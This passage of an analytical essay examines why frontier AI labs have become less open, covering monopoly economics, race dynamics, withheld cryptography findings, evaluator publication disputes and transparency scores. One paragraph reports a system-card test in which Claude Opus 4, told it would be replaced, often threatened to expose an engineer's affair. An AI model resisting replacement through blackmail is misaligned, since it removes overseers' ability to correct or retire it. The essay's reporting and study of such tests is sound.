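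AT&T was also slow to use its own discoveries. Butler (2010), who co-wrote a history of Western Electric, argues in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* that a monopoly could afford basic research partly because it could spread out the introduction of disruptive inventions until it had earned enough from them. Anyone who wants to recreate the conditions for Bell Labs would have to accept these delays.

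### Companies that had no monopoly to lose

The breakup of one monopoly cannot explain why companies in general now publish a smaller share of the world's science. Larivière and colleagues sorted 28.4 million papers from 1980 to 2014 by their authors' employers, using fractional counting. Industry's share of all papers roughly halved to about 3%, and its share in engineering and technology fell from 25% to 3%. In physics, private industry's share of basic research articles fell from about 10% in 1988 to less than 3% in 2005, according to Physics Today's *Nobel prize recalls bygone era of big industry science*.

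The number of papers published by industry in the United States also fell, from more than 15,500 a year in the early 1990s to fewer than 9,900 in 2014. Companies also came to rely on university co-authors, who contributed to 21% of industry papers in 1980 and 76% in 2014.

Larivière and colleagues compared these numbers with official statistics on research spending and found that American companies had not cut their funding of basic research. They concluded that industry's research had become less visible to other scientists, at least partly because companies feared giving away trade secrets. Companies' share of US patents rose from 73.7% in 1976 to 87.6% in 2014, which fits the idea that they were still inventing. Larivière also suggested that companies may be paying universities to do their basic research. The resulting papers would be public but wouldn't count as industry's because they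 would carry university addresses.

These trends cover industries with many competitors and industries with few, so they don't isolate the effect of monopoly. They do suggest that the decline of Bell Labs was the largest example of a general corporate retreat from science, more than the result of one court case. The trends also end just before the AI labs' most open years. Corporate publishing in AI revived in the 2010s even as industry's share of all science stayed low, and Google is the obvious place to look for evidence that monopoly profits paid for open research, as at Bell.

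### Google while search paid the bills

Google's main business before ChatGPT was selling advertisements beside search results. In 2021 advertising brought in about $209 billion of its parent company's $258 billion in revenue. In 2024 a US federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Like Bell, Google had a protected source of income and could spend some of that income on research with no immediate use.

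Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, which draws on a biography of DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis, credits Google's money with letting DeepMind's scientists pursue long-term research without worrying much about revenue. Hassabis and a co-founder had nevertheless spent years trying to make DeepMind independent of Google, with a $1 billion pledge from the investor Reid Hoffman.

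Publishing did little harm to Google's business in those years because Google used AI research to improve its products rather than selling the research itself. A competitor could use the method in Google's paper on model distillation to build smaller speech and image models, but it would not get Google's index of the web, its users or its advertisers. Those assets protected Google's business, as telephone lines protected Bell's.

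Secure profits do not automatically lead to papers, however. Larivière and colleagues found that Google had about ten times as many patents as papers in 2014, when search was already hugely profitable. They counted articles, notes and reviews, so they probably missed many of Google's conference papers. The omission matters less for Apple, which had published at most ten papers a year since 1998 but received 2,200 patents in 2014. Apple was one of the most profitable companies in the world, but its researchers worked on products it was about to sell, and it said little about those products.

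Google's later behaviour helps to separate the effect of money from the effect of rivalry. After ChatGPT came out, Google still had its search profits, but its research became the thing it was competing to sell. Axios describes DeepMind as the only major AI lab that is not also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Hassabis said he felt no immediate pressure to make money through things like advertising. If secure funding were enough to keep a lab open, Google DeepMind should be much more open than OpenAI or Anthropic. Yet Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) names all three among the companies that no longer disclose details such as training code and dataset size for some of their largest models. This points to rivalry as the reason, though worries about misuse also grew during the same years.

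### Is there a model monopoly?

The monopoly explanation can apply to the present only if some lab has a monopoly, and revenue alone cannot show that. Market power is the ability to keep prices above cost because customers lack good alternatives. Economists often measure it with the Lerner index,

$$\frac{P - C}{P} = \frac{1}{e},$$

where $P$ is the price, $C$ is the cost of serving one more customer and $e$ is the percentage of sales a company would lose by raising its price 1%. The equality holds for a company that sets its most profitable price.

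In an invented example, two labs each have $10 billion in annual revenue. The first has few competitors and loses 2% of its sales when it raises its price 1%, so half of its price is margin and it has $5 billion left after running costs. The second has close competitors and loses 10%, so its margin is a tenth of its price, leaving $1 billion to pay for training, research and salaries. Only the first could afford to run something like Bell Labs, a difference that revenue figures would not show.

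Even a high margin over running costs would be weak evidence of monopoly in AI, because a lab must also recover the large cost of training its models. OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, according to Axios, and was testing advertisements to show that it could earn a sustainable income. Losses don't rule out market power, since a company may accept them now to win customers it can charge more later, but it cannot fund open research from monopoly profits it has not yet made.

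The quality of competing models is better evidence, and it suggests a close race. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Eight days later, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that OpenAI's new model roughly tied it on an index of many benchmarks. A year earlier, OpenAI had declared an internal "code red" under similar pressure from Google's Gemini. If customers choose mainly on quality, no leading lab can raise its prices much without losing customers.

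Cheaper models also limit prices, though less tightly. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, performs about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. But an OLMo 3 model scored 78.1% on AIME, a mathematics competition, while the other models in the comparison scored above 91%. Customers with simpler work can therefore switch to a cheap model, but those who need the best one have only a handful of suppliers.

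Even when two models tie on benchmarks, customers may find it hard to switch. A company may have built its software around one lab's model, and a person may prefer the chatbot that already remembers their conversations. The strongest evidence of market power would be a lab raising its prices and keeping its customers while an equally good model stayed cheaper. The present evidence is consistent with a few large companies competing, which is neither monopoly nor open competition.

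Concentration is easier to see among the labs' suppliers. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Market power among these suppliers would raise the labs' costs and leave them less money for research of any kind.

### Why a contested lead favours secrecy

A close race can make secrecy more valuable than a monopoly does, even though the monopolist earns more. Suppose two labs share a market and customers drift towards the one with the better model. A simple formula for a lab's share of the profits is

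$$s(L) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-L/k}},$$

where $L$ is its lead in months (negative if it is behind), $k$ sets how slowly customers respond to a difference in quality, and $e$ is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Let $k$ be 2 and the total profit $100 million a month.

If the labs are level, each earns $50 million a month. A lab that publishes a result and falls one month behind sees its share drop to about 38%, which costs it roughly $12 million a month. A lab twelve months ahead earns almost the whole $100 million, and giving up one month of its lead costs it only about $160,000 a month. The dominant lab therefore earns about twice as much and loses about one seventy-fifth as much by publishing the same result.

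The formula also implies that a lab far behind loses almost nothing by publishing. It may even gain if the paper attracts good researchers. The labs with the most reason to hide their methods are therefore those closest to each other, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which are nearly tied.

The formula leaves out competitors that do not exist yet. A monopolist has the most profit to lose if a paper helps someone new enter its market, and the transformer paper did roughly that to Google. Bell could ignore this danger because a newcomer needed access to Bell's network as well as its science. Google's hold on search protected it less well, since a chatbot could answer questions without a search engine.

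A secure lead therefore encourages publishing only when it rests on something rivals cannot copy from papers. A lab that led mainly because it had the most computing power could publish its algorithms and stay ahead, but a lab that led mainly because of its algorithms would have reason to keep them private, even if its lead were large.

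## The case that labs withhold research for safety and security

Some AI researchers argued for secrecy before the labs had much to sell. They thought publishing a result could help someone misuse AI, or could narrow the gap between competing developers so much that none would dare to slow down. A lab that accepts this argument will withhold some results even if publishing them would not hurt its business.

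### How openness could tighten a race

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, set out the argument about racing. He used "openness" mostly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He thought a little more openness would probably do good for some years because useful techniques would spread faster, but he worried about the period just before someone builds superintelligent AI, AI far more capable than people.

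If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them will be close to the front. Suppose a lab needs six months to build and test a way of controlling its finished system. A lab with a year's lead could do this and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would fall behind a competitor that might be less careful. Safeguards that make a system less effective raise the same problem. Bostrom imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Only a developer with a large lead could use it without being overtaken.

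The number of developers matters too, since it takes only one to go ahead without safeguards. If each of $n$ labs has a probability $q$ of doing so, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

If $q$ is 10%, a made-up figure, the chance is 27% for three labs and 88% for twenty. Bostrom made this point in words. Real labs would not decide independently, because one lab hurrying would push the others to hurry too.

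Bostrom also saw drawbacks in secrecy. It makes a small group more likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, and it excludes outsiders who could find safety problems. He thought developers could fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they get more objective feedback on capability. On balance he judged the tighter race the more serious problem for humanity's long-term survival, but he called his analysis tentative. Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that safety researchers disagreed among themselves and that many people feared concentrating the power to build advanced AI in a few hands.

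The safety and security argument supports selective secrecy. Bostrom wrote that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. He also noted that a lab could publish freely while advanced AI was far off and restrict publication later. But a lab that can stop publishing at any time has made no credible promise to share.

OpenAI's founders discussed a plan like this almost from the start. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led its research, wrote to Elon Musk and others that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, but that sharing everything was the best recruitment strategy in the meantime. OpenAI released the email in 2024, during a legal dispute with Musk. OpenAI therefore planned to become less open before it had any product, though its early openness was partly a way to hire people.

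### Commitments made before the revenue

In its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. OpenAI was then a non-profit with nothing to sell, though it already expected to need "substantial resources".

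OpenAI acted on the forecast ten months later. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text for several paragraphs, and said it would not release the full model because people might use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released the smallest of four versions first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent graduates of Brown University had trained and released their own copy of the full model in August, so the delay protected the public for about six months at most.

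OpenAI's choice of what to withhold about GPT-2 suggests that it was more concerned about misuse than competition. It published a paper describing the model's design and training, but kept back the trained model, the training data and the training code. A competitor such as Google could have built an equivalent from the paper. The delay in releasing the model held up people without the skill or money to train their own, whom a policy against misuse would target and a commercial policy would mostly ignore. With GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI also withheld the method, citing both competition and safety.

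Anthropic's policy was stricter about methods. In a March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, it said it generally did not publish research on making AI more capable because it did not want to speed up progress. It had trained a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. This hurt Anthropic commercially, because ChatGPT came out that November and won the public's attention. A lab that cared only about returns would probably have put its chatbot on sale first.

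These dates count against the idea that labs became secretive only once they were earning money, but less against the economic argument that secrecy depends on expected returns. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm less than a month after it announced GPT-2, so it was almost certainly planning the arm when it decided to withhold the model. Microsoft invested its first billion dollars that July, and its total investment had passed $13 billion by 2024, according to the Fletcher School. The 2016 email and the Charter are better evidence because OpenAI wrote them well before these events. However, both only state intentions, and OpenAI kept publishing detailed papers about its largest models until 2020.

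### Copying, theft and the code-breaking research of 2026

Labs also worry about people who take research without permission. One method is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a competitor's model. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning from users and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. In January 2025 it said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models.

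Copying a model can endanger the public, because the copy may lack the original's safeguards, and it can also take business from the lab that built the original. Either concern would lead a lab to hide its model's reasoning, so hiding it is weak evidence of which concern matters more to the lab.

A clearer case came on 5 December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and said they were "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines".

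*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the labs have not broken the encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. It also reports that the Trump administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. Withholding publication does not prevent theft, so the only complete protection is not to do the research.

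Sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI code-breaking research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency. The story, published in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, dates Anthropic's pause to October and Google's to November. The sources also said that the NSA was considering requiring security clearances for such work and a right to see significant findings first. The NSA has disputed that it asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The evidence for the pauses therefore comes from anonymous sources, while the decision not to publish is on the record.

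The companies' positions differ slightly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in code-breaking research. The joint statement defends the research itself, on the grounds that American labs are not the only ones doing it and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time.

Government pressure gives labs another reason for secrecy, separate from their own ethical concerns and commercial interests. It affects models as well as papers. In June 2026 the US government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market until the company had strengthened their security (Fortune, 2026). A lab that expects similar treatment may withhold a hazardous result to avoid trouble with regulators, whatever it thinks of the danger.

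### Does hiding a weakness protect anyone?

Computer security specialists have argued about whether secrecy improves security for much longer than AI researchers have. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military code should stay secure even if the enemy knows how the system works. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, describe how his principle became the consensus of the field. They accept that hiding a well-protected system can make an attacker's job harder, but they object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, because someone else can still find a hidden flaw and other designers cannot learn from it.

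In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) applies the same reasoning to the NSA's reported plans, arguing that limits on researchers who look for weaknesses could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

The security field's usual compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the affected developers privately, gives them time to repair it and then publishes. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far followed the private steps. They expect to move their own systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027 but gave no date for releasing their methods.

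Delaying disclosure also has drawbacks. Neither the companies nor the government identified the affected standards, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes the alarming speculation that resulted. Some people feared that banks and large parts of the internet were only days or weeks from being vulnerable.

The comparison with software flaws is limited because a company can fix a program, after which the published flaw is mostly harmless. No similar fix would make a better method of training AI safe to publish, so a lab that withholds one for safety reasons has no obvious date to release it. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that AI raises problems that other security-critical systems do not.

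### Where the two motives predict different choices

The publishing rule for a lab that cares only about profit compared the benefit of publishing, $B$, with the expected loss to rivals, $p \times T \times M$. A lab that also cares about the public would publish if

$$B + S > p \times T \times M + H,$$

where $S$ is the value it places on the safety benefit of publication and $H$ the value it places on the expected harm. A purely commercial lab treats $S$ and $H$ as zero. A lab guided only by safety ignores the other terms and publishes when $S$ exceeds $H$. The motives can be told apart only where these two calculations give different answers.

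Commercial and safety concerns are both reasons to withhold most of what the labs now keep private. A commercial lab withholds a better training method because publishing it would help rivals. Bostrom argues that helping rivals catch up makes the race closer, so a lab worried about racing would withhold the method too. Anthropic may sincerely refuse to publish capabilities research for safety reasons, but a profit-seeking lab in its position would do the same.

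| Result | Safety motive | Commercial motive |
|---|---|---|
| A better way to train models | Withhold | Withhold |
| A dangerous finding that rivals could not use in products | Withhold | Publish for prestige |
| A safety technique that would also improve rivals' products | Publish | Withhold |
| Evidence that the lab's own model misbehaved or its safeguards failed | Publish, after any repair | Withhold |

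Anthropic's cryptography research helps test the safety explanation because the company published some findings and withheld others. It published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new encryption designed to resist quantum computers. According to Johnson, these papers describe theoretical weaknesses that are not serious enough to make anyone abandon the algorithms. Anthropic withheld its findings about standards already in use. Neither set of findings would help a competitor sell a better chatbot, and both would have brought Anthropic scientific credit. The main difference is how dangerous they would be to publish, which favours the safety explanation. The evidence is not conclusive, because publishing an attack on the encryption that banks and governments rely on would also have badly damaged Anthropic's business.

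Anthropic has also published safety techniques that its rivals could use. In December 2022 it described Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. The method saves developers money because they need fewer people to label harmful answers. That was a commercial reason to keep it secret, but Anthropic was not yet selling a chatbot, and it gained something from publishing because it competes partly on its reputation for care.

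### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

Evidence of a lab's own failures is the hardest test of the claim that labs withhold research for safety, because publishing it helps the public but embarrasses the company. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised outside evaluators "editorial independence".

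On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control in private negotiations over what evaluators could publish, because the findings might reveal trade secrets. The companies also worried that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to competitors. Measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators and barring an evaluator at one lab from working at another at the same time.

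Those measures suit the stated worry, since they limit the information evaluators can take away without limiting their conclusions. Control over publication is more troubling. Another source told Reuters that information labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what is needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. Both companies were also seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible public offerings, so a damaging report could be very expensive for them.

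The labs disputed parts of this account. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic replied that its previous evaluators choose their own methods and decide what to publish. Firms that are new to evaluating its models must let it check and approve their reports until they have more experience. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said that it normally takes out confidential details and that evaluators are free to disclose any large cuts.

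Anonymous sources said that both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Stan also mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, under which labs let review firms publish confidential details without the company's consent. The companies' positions were therefore still changing.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that Anthropic keeps some information private because it could help malicious actors, and other information, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive.

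What a lab cuts from its publications is better evidence of its motive than how many cuts it makes. Commercial and safety motives would both lead a lab to remove a training method, and a safety motive would also lead it to remove working instructions for an attack. The amount of computing power a lab used would be little help to a criminal, so a lab that removes that figure is more likely to be protecting its business, although publishing it might also spur a competitor to speed up. If a lab removed an account of its own model deceiving staff, or of a monitoring system failing to notice, safety could justify the cut only while the account would help someone exploit the failure. OpenAI lets evaluators report large cuts, which would reveal that something was missing, but outsiders could judge the motive only if the evaluators could also say what kind of information it was.

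## The case that labs now publish in other forms

The explanations based on profit, monopoly and safety all depend on labs sharing less than they used to. Paper counts are poor evidence of this because databases like Scopus miss most of what labs post on their own websites. The labs may have changed the form of their publications more than the amount.

Speed gives labs a good reason to publish in other forms. NeurIPS takes submissions in May and holds its conference in December. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so a reviewed paper about Fable 5 would have reached the conference after Fable 5.2 went on sale. A lab can release a technical report, a blog post or model weights on the day it launches the model.

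Labs also write documents that had no real equivalent in the 2010s. One is the system card, a safety document released with a model that covers its abilities, the tests for dangerous behaviour and the safeguards. OpenAI attached one to its GPT-4 report in 2023. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, described a test with a fictional scenario in which the model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and often threatened to reveal the engineer's affair. A purely commercial lab would have had good reason to hide that result. But the same card covered the training data in a few general sentences.

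Partly open releases can still help outsiders. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, cites a common definition of open-source AI as a system that anyone may use, study, modify and share for any purpose. Many companies that call their models open allow only some of this, which critics call "open washing". Foster argues that even partly open resources let other firms cut costs and build skills, and may help some of them compete with the leaders. Meta's Llama models and the open-weight models from Chinese labs are the usual examples.

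### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. An unreleased OpenAI model produced the manuscripts, which report solutions or progress on 372 problems. This is the best recent evidence that a lab can publish a great deal outside journals and conferences.

OpenAI's model produced results faster than any conference could have published them. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training it on 28 August. By 21 September the model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem and more than 100 other long-standing questions. The manuscripts came out 39 days after training began. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

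The response to a smaller release in August seems to have influenced what OpenAI disclosed in October. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, and an estimate of the cost of finding them. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. Mathematicians complained about the company's academic conduct. In *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), the mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that "OpenAI is now fully participating in high-level research" and should meet the same academic standards as everyone else. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results and was meeting those standards.

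The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, then tried to write the standards down. It surveyed mathematicians and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) came out a week before the October manuscripts, and OpenAI said it had drawn on the recommendations. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and Constantin's report show how far the company followed the advice.

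| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Name the model | "Internal frontier model" |
| Summarise the model's reasoning for each result | Ten summaries for the whole release |
| Give the time taken and estimated cost | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking for the average result |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | About 4,000 problems attempted |
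| Use a repository that no AI lab controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository, while it looks at community-run alternatives |
| Supply computer-checkable proofs as far as possible | Lean versions of many proofs |
| Pay for work that helps people understand the results | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

AGMAI's main request was that labs stop testing advanced problems on private models. It warned of a "two-tier system" in which the labs get ahead of everyone else. OpenAI refused, saying that it needed to keep evaluating its internal models to develop better tools for scientists, and that it was working towards releasing this model.

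OpenAI could have followed every line of the table without explaining how it built the model. Mathematicians want to understand the proofs, so AGMAI did not ask for the model's design, size, training data or training method, and OpenAI's statement contains none of them. A proof contains its own method, so anyone with the right training can read it, check it and use it in further work. The manuscripts therefore count as open publication in mathematics. In AI research, the result is a model that can solve these problems, and the method is how OpenAI trained it. Because OpenAI did not disclose that method, the release gives AI researchers little more than an impressive set of test scores.

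A profit-seeking lab would make the same choice about what to publish and what to withhold. A theorem about fluid flow doesn't help a rival build a better chatbot, but it shows customers, recruits and investors how good OpenAI's model is. AGMAI asked labs not to use mathematical results as marketing, but the results have advertising value whether or not OpenAI intended it. The new forms of publication are therefore compatible with the commercial explanation for secrecy.

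Releasing so many manuscripts at once also left readers to check them. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three because a sign error broke an argument in one and the construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, adds that the company revised 14 others. A campaign group of professional mathematicians called the mass release a display of power and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, reposted the group's statement.

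Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, and OpenAI corrected the errors far faster than most journals would have. This way of publishing is workable in mathematics because Lean lets a computer do much of a reviewer's job. Research on training models has no equivalent. If a lab reports that a new technique improved its model, others can check the claim only by training a model with it, which requires a full description of the technique and often a great deal of computing power.

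### Access to models and their code

What the labs release about AI itself is a more direct test. Stanford HAI reported that nearly half of the notable models of 2025 came out through an API and that 80 of the 95 had no public training code.

The number of API-only releases has risen steadily since 2020. An API is more useful to most people than a paper, since anyone with a credit card can use the model. Researchers can also learn from an API by sending the model thousands of questions and studying the answers. But these experiments are hard to repeat because the developer can change or withdraw the model at any time, and the answers reveal little about how the model was trained.

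Frontier labs have also stopped reporting basic facts they once gave routinely, including parameter count and training time, for several of their largest models. As a result, the largest reported parameter count has stayed near a trillion for three years, since about the time ChatGPT came out. Stanford HAI thinks the real numbers have probably kept growing.

### How the transparency index scores companies

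The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a good test of whether labs have merely changed format, because it gives equal credit for information wherever a company publishes it, whether in a blog post or a conference paper. The index lists 100 items that a company could disclose about its flagship model, in 15 areas including data acquisition, model access and monitoring after release. A company earns a point for each item it has made public in enough detail.

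The average transparency score fell by 18 points from 2024 to 2025, which suggests that labs did not just move their disclosures from papers to other documents. Stanford HAI sorts the 13 companies scored in 2025 into three groups, with scores of around 75, 35 and 15. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and that of the French company Mistral fell from 55 to 18. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, having published nothing about their training data or their models' risks.

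IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it. Without IBM, the 2025 average would have been about 35 instead of 40.

Some of the fall may come from harder questions, so it is safer to compare companies that faced the same questions. Researchers have scored six companies in all three editions. In 2023 Meta ranked first among the six and OpenAI second. In 2025 OpenAI ranked fifth and Meta sixth, while the Israeli company AI21 Labs had risen from fifth to first. The new questions could have suited some companies better than others, but they are unlikely to explain a reversal this large.

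Stanford HAI concludes that a company's score depends mainly on how much the company cares about transparency, rather than on industry-wide incentives. But different incentives within the industry could explain the wide spread of scores equally well. IBM and AI21 Labs do not compete to have the most capable model, and they sell largely to businesses that want to know what they are buying, so they lose little by disclosing their methods and may win customers.

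A company can release a model's weights and still disclose little about it. Developers of open-weight models score higher on the index on average, but Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, three of the most influential, are all quite opaque. Ten of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish none of the key information about their models' energy use, carbon emissions or water use.

A company could earn nearly every point on the index without describing a new technique, because the index covers facts about a product and how its developer handles it. A company could also publish excellent research on other subjects and score badly. The index shows that the largest labs tell the public less about their main models than they used to, but not whether they share fewer ideas.

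### Anthropic's training compute

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. Labs rarely release figures that outsiders can check their estimates against. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the number of operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report.

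Labs usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI, whose figures Stanford HAI uses, bases its estimates on the developer's hardware and how long it ran, or counts the operations that the model's design and training data would require. If it lacks the information for either method, it can compare the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. This comparison is inaccurate when a lab is unusually efficient.

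Suppose a model's performance depends on its effective compute,

$$E = a \times C,$$

where $C$ is the number of operations used in training and $a$ is how much the lab's algorithms get out of each operation. An outsider can judge $E$ from benchmarks but must borrow a value of $a$ from some other lab, $a_0$. The estimate is then

$$\hat{C} = \frac{E}{a_0} = \frac{a}{a_0}\,C.$$

In an invented example, a lab trains a model with $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, using algorithms four times as efficient as the comparison lab's. An outsider would estimate $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, four times too many. The error also hides the reason for progress. If the lab doubles its efficiency the next year with the same compute, the outsider will think it doubled its compute. Secrecy about algorithms therefore makes compute estimates less accurate too.

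Mistakes like this affect the law. California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans, sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations. McCandlish said that a rule based only on that number could miss some capable models. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of $10^{25}$ for large developers, even though it expects the change to cover more of its own models than most competitors'. Lawmakers who chose a threshold from public estimates were using figures that only the labs could correct.

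Missing disclosures also weaken comparisons between countries. Stanford HAI finds that American models use more training compute than Chinese ones, but it cannot fully confirm this for recent years because the American developers have not reported their numbers. If outsiders have overestimated other American labs' compute as well, the gap is smaller than it looks.

The disclosure also bears on whether publishing algorithms is safe. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses a proposal to make algorithmic progress public safely by having governments monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit it. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters could use the published algorithms. This strengthens the safety case for keeping algorithms secret, and outsiders could not have known it until a lab published its numbers.

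Anthropic's figure is only an upper bound, and it covers "most" models. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong user, replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than $10^{26}$ operations. McCandlish acknowledged that even this limited disclosure brought a competitive disadvantage, but thought the subject had become too important to keep secret.

### How much a release is worth

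The labs have recently begun to publish information of a kind they used to guard closely. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's pretraining loss curve, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before the later training that turns it into an assistant. Researchers often convert the loss into perplexity,

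$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}},$$

so a perplexity of 8 means that the model is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. Pachocki wanted labs to agree on limits based partly on this measure and not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from a Chinese AI news outlet, points out that Anthropic's curve includes three models from August, September and November that it has not released.

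A loss curve helps a government judge how fast the labs are moving. A competitor can learn from the curve how far behind it is, but not how to catch up. The same is true of most of what Anthropic now reports about its own progress. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it allocates its computing power.

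Even a detailed public document can omit the evidence readers need to check it. In November 2026 the evaluator METR, which had unusually good access to Anthropic, assessed how much AI was speeding up AI research there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", a reason consistent with both commercial interest and worry about a race. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to rely on METR's judgement because they cannot repeat its reasoning.

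For mathematicians, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts may be among the most valuable things any company has published. But Google's one paper on the transformer was more useful than all of them to companies that want to train better language models, because it described a method they could adopt, while OpenAI's results depend on a model nobody else has.

The number of documents will probably become a worse measure of how much a lab shares. According to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), a summit of 32 mathematicians in October 2026 recommended that their field make room for databases and interactive work alongside ordinary papers, which a count of papers would miss. AI also makes papers much easier to produce. OpenAI's model needed one prompt and about three hours of computing for a typical result, so a lab with enough computers can publish many results without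 revealing anything about how it trains its models.

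## Have the labs' published papers declined?

Paper counts can show whether companies still publish at AI conferences and in preprint repositories, though not what they leave out of their papers. Companies' share of conference papers peaked around 2020 and then fell, but the number of papers they publish probably did not. Company researchers now post at least three times as many preprints as in 2021. There is less evidence on the frontier labs specifically, because most counts group all companies together, from Google to ten-person startups.

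### Companies' share of conference papers

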